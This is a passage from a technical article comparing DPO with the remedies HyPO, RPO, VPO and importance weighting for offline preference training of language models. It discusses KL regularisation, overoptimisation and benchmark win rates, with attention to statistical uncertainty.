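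They checked the idea on a problem with four actions by comparing the directions of the squared term's gradient and the true KL gradient. Without weighting, the two directions diverged for small $\beta$, where the policy moves far from the reference, and could even become opposed. With weighting, they stayed closely aligned for every $\beta$ from 0.05 to 1.

That calculation averages over all four actions, whereas a real dataset leaves out most possible answers. If an answer appears in no logged pair, making it more likely doesn't increase the weight of any pair. Once the policy has moved 99% of its probability to such an answer and reduced the others in proportion, the weight of every logged pair falls by a factor of 10,000, and the updates do almost nothing to bring the policy back.

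Reweighting can also amplify labels that favour a response by chance. When the policy in the running example picks C 11% of the time and B 58%, each comparison of C with A counts about seven times as much as one of B with A. The weighted dataset still contains only the same two labels for C against A, whereas fresh sampling would produce more pairs with C for a judge to label independently, and C's chance wins would average out.

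### Evidence from trained models

Tests of HyPO and RPO used models that are now old and small, with GPT-4 as the judge. In one task, TL;DR, models summarise online posts. AlpacaEval 2.0 has 805 questions, and a model's score is the percentage of its answers that the judge prefers to GPT-4's, adjusted for length.

| Starting model and test | DPO | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B, TL;DR win rate | 42.2 | 46.4 (HyPO) |
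| Pythia 2.8B, TL;DR win rate | 44.4 | 50.5 (HyPO) |
| Llama 3 8B, AlpacaEval | 28.4 | 30.7 (HyPO) |
| Mistral 7B, AlpacaEval | 21.2 | 23.3 (RPO) |
| Gemma 7B, AlpacaEval | 15.4 | 15.5 (RPO) |

HyPO's gains on summarisation are the most convincing, because Song and colleagues averaged them over three runs and the KL divergence from the reference model also fell, from 69 to 49 for the larger model. HyPO still did worse than full RLHF on this task. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 marks conversations out of 10, DPO lowered Llama 3's score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it almost unchanged at 8.09.

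RPO's lead over DPO is harder to distinguish from chance. On 150 held-out prompts, GPT-4 preferred RPO's answers to DPO's 56% of the time for Mistral and 54% for Gemma, but a win rate near 50% on that many prompts has a standard error of about 4 points. The AlpacaEval gain for Mistral is 2.1 points, and the score's standard error is about 1.5.

Liu and colleagues also report that DPO steadily lowered the probability of the preferred answers in the dataset, and that RPO largely prevented this. They attribute the decline to overoptimisation. But RPO's extra term directly rewards a high probability for those answers, so preventing the decline isn't independent evidence that the policy is better.

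A decline in the preferred answer's probability is not always harmful, as Song and colleagues point out. In a simple version of their argument, three answers have the features (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1), and the reference policy picks each a third of the time. Judges compare only the first two and prefer the second. A policy that is linear in these features learns to favour the second feature, which the third answer has the most of. The third answer's probability might rise to 87% while the preferred answer's falls to 12%. If the true reward is linear in the same features, the third answer is the best one, and a penalty that holds the policy to the preferred answers would prevent the improvement. A falling probability therefore shows that the policy is extrapolating, but does not show whether the extrapolation is correct.

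VPO's test on fixed data shows overoptimisation more directly because the questions have known answers. Mei and colleagues trained three models on multiple-choice science questions from the ARC-Challenge dataset, pairing each correct answer with each of the wrong ones. DPO's accuracy dropped markedly after 1,000 training steps and kept falling, while VPO's held steady. The labels were free of errors, so this result shows that VPO protects against training for too long, but provides little evidence of how it handles misleading labels like those for C.

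Nguyen and colleagues report that importance weighting reduced overoptimisation, especially at low $\beta$, where their theory predicts the largest benefit, and that it did better than other methods designed to reduce it. The HyPO, RPO and VPO tests on fixed data used models with at most 13 billion parameters, all available by 2024, so the results don't establish how much the remedies help the far larger models of 2026.

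Liu et al. and Mei et al. both fine-tuned the same version of Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 60,000 prompts, so their papers allow a rough comparison between making better use of old labels and collecting new ones.

| Training of the same starting model | AlpacaEval score |
|---|---|
| DPO on fixed labels | 21.2 |
| RPO on fixed labels | 23.3 |
| DPO with three rounds of new labels | 22.2 |
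| VPO with new labels, best round | 22.5 |

A small ranking model supplied the new labels. The two groups' scores for the untrained starting model differ by 0.8 points, so the gaps in the table are too small to rank the methods. In this case, adding a supervised term to DPO helped about as much as three rounds of new comparisons.
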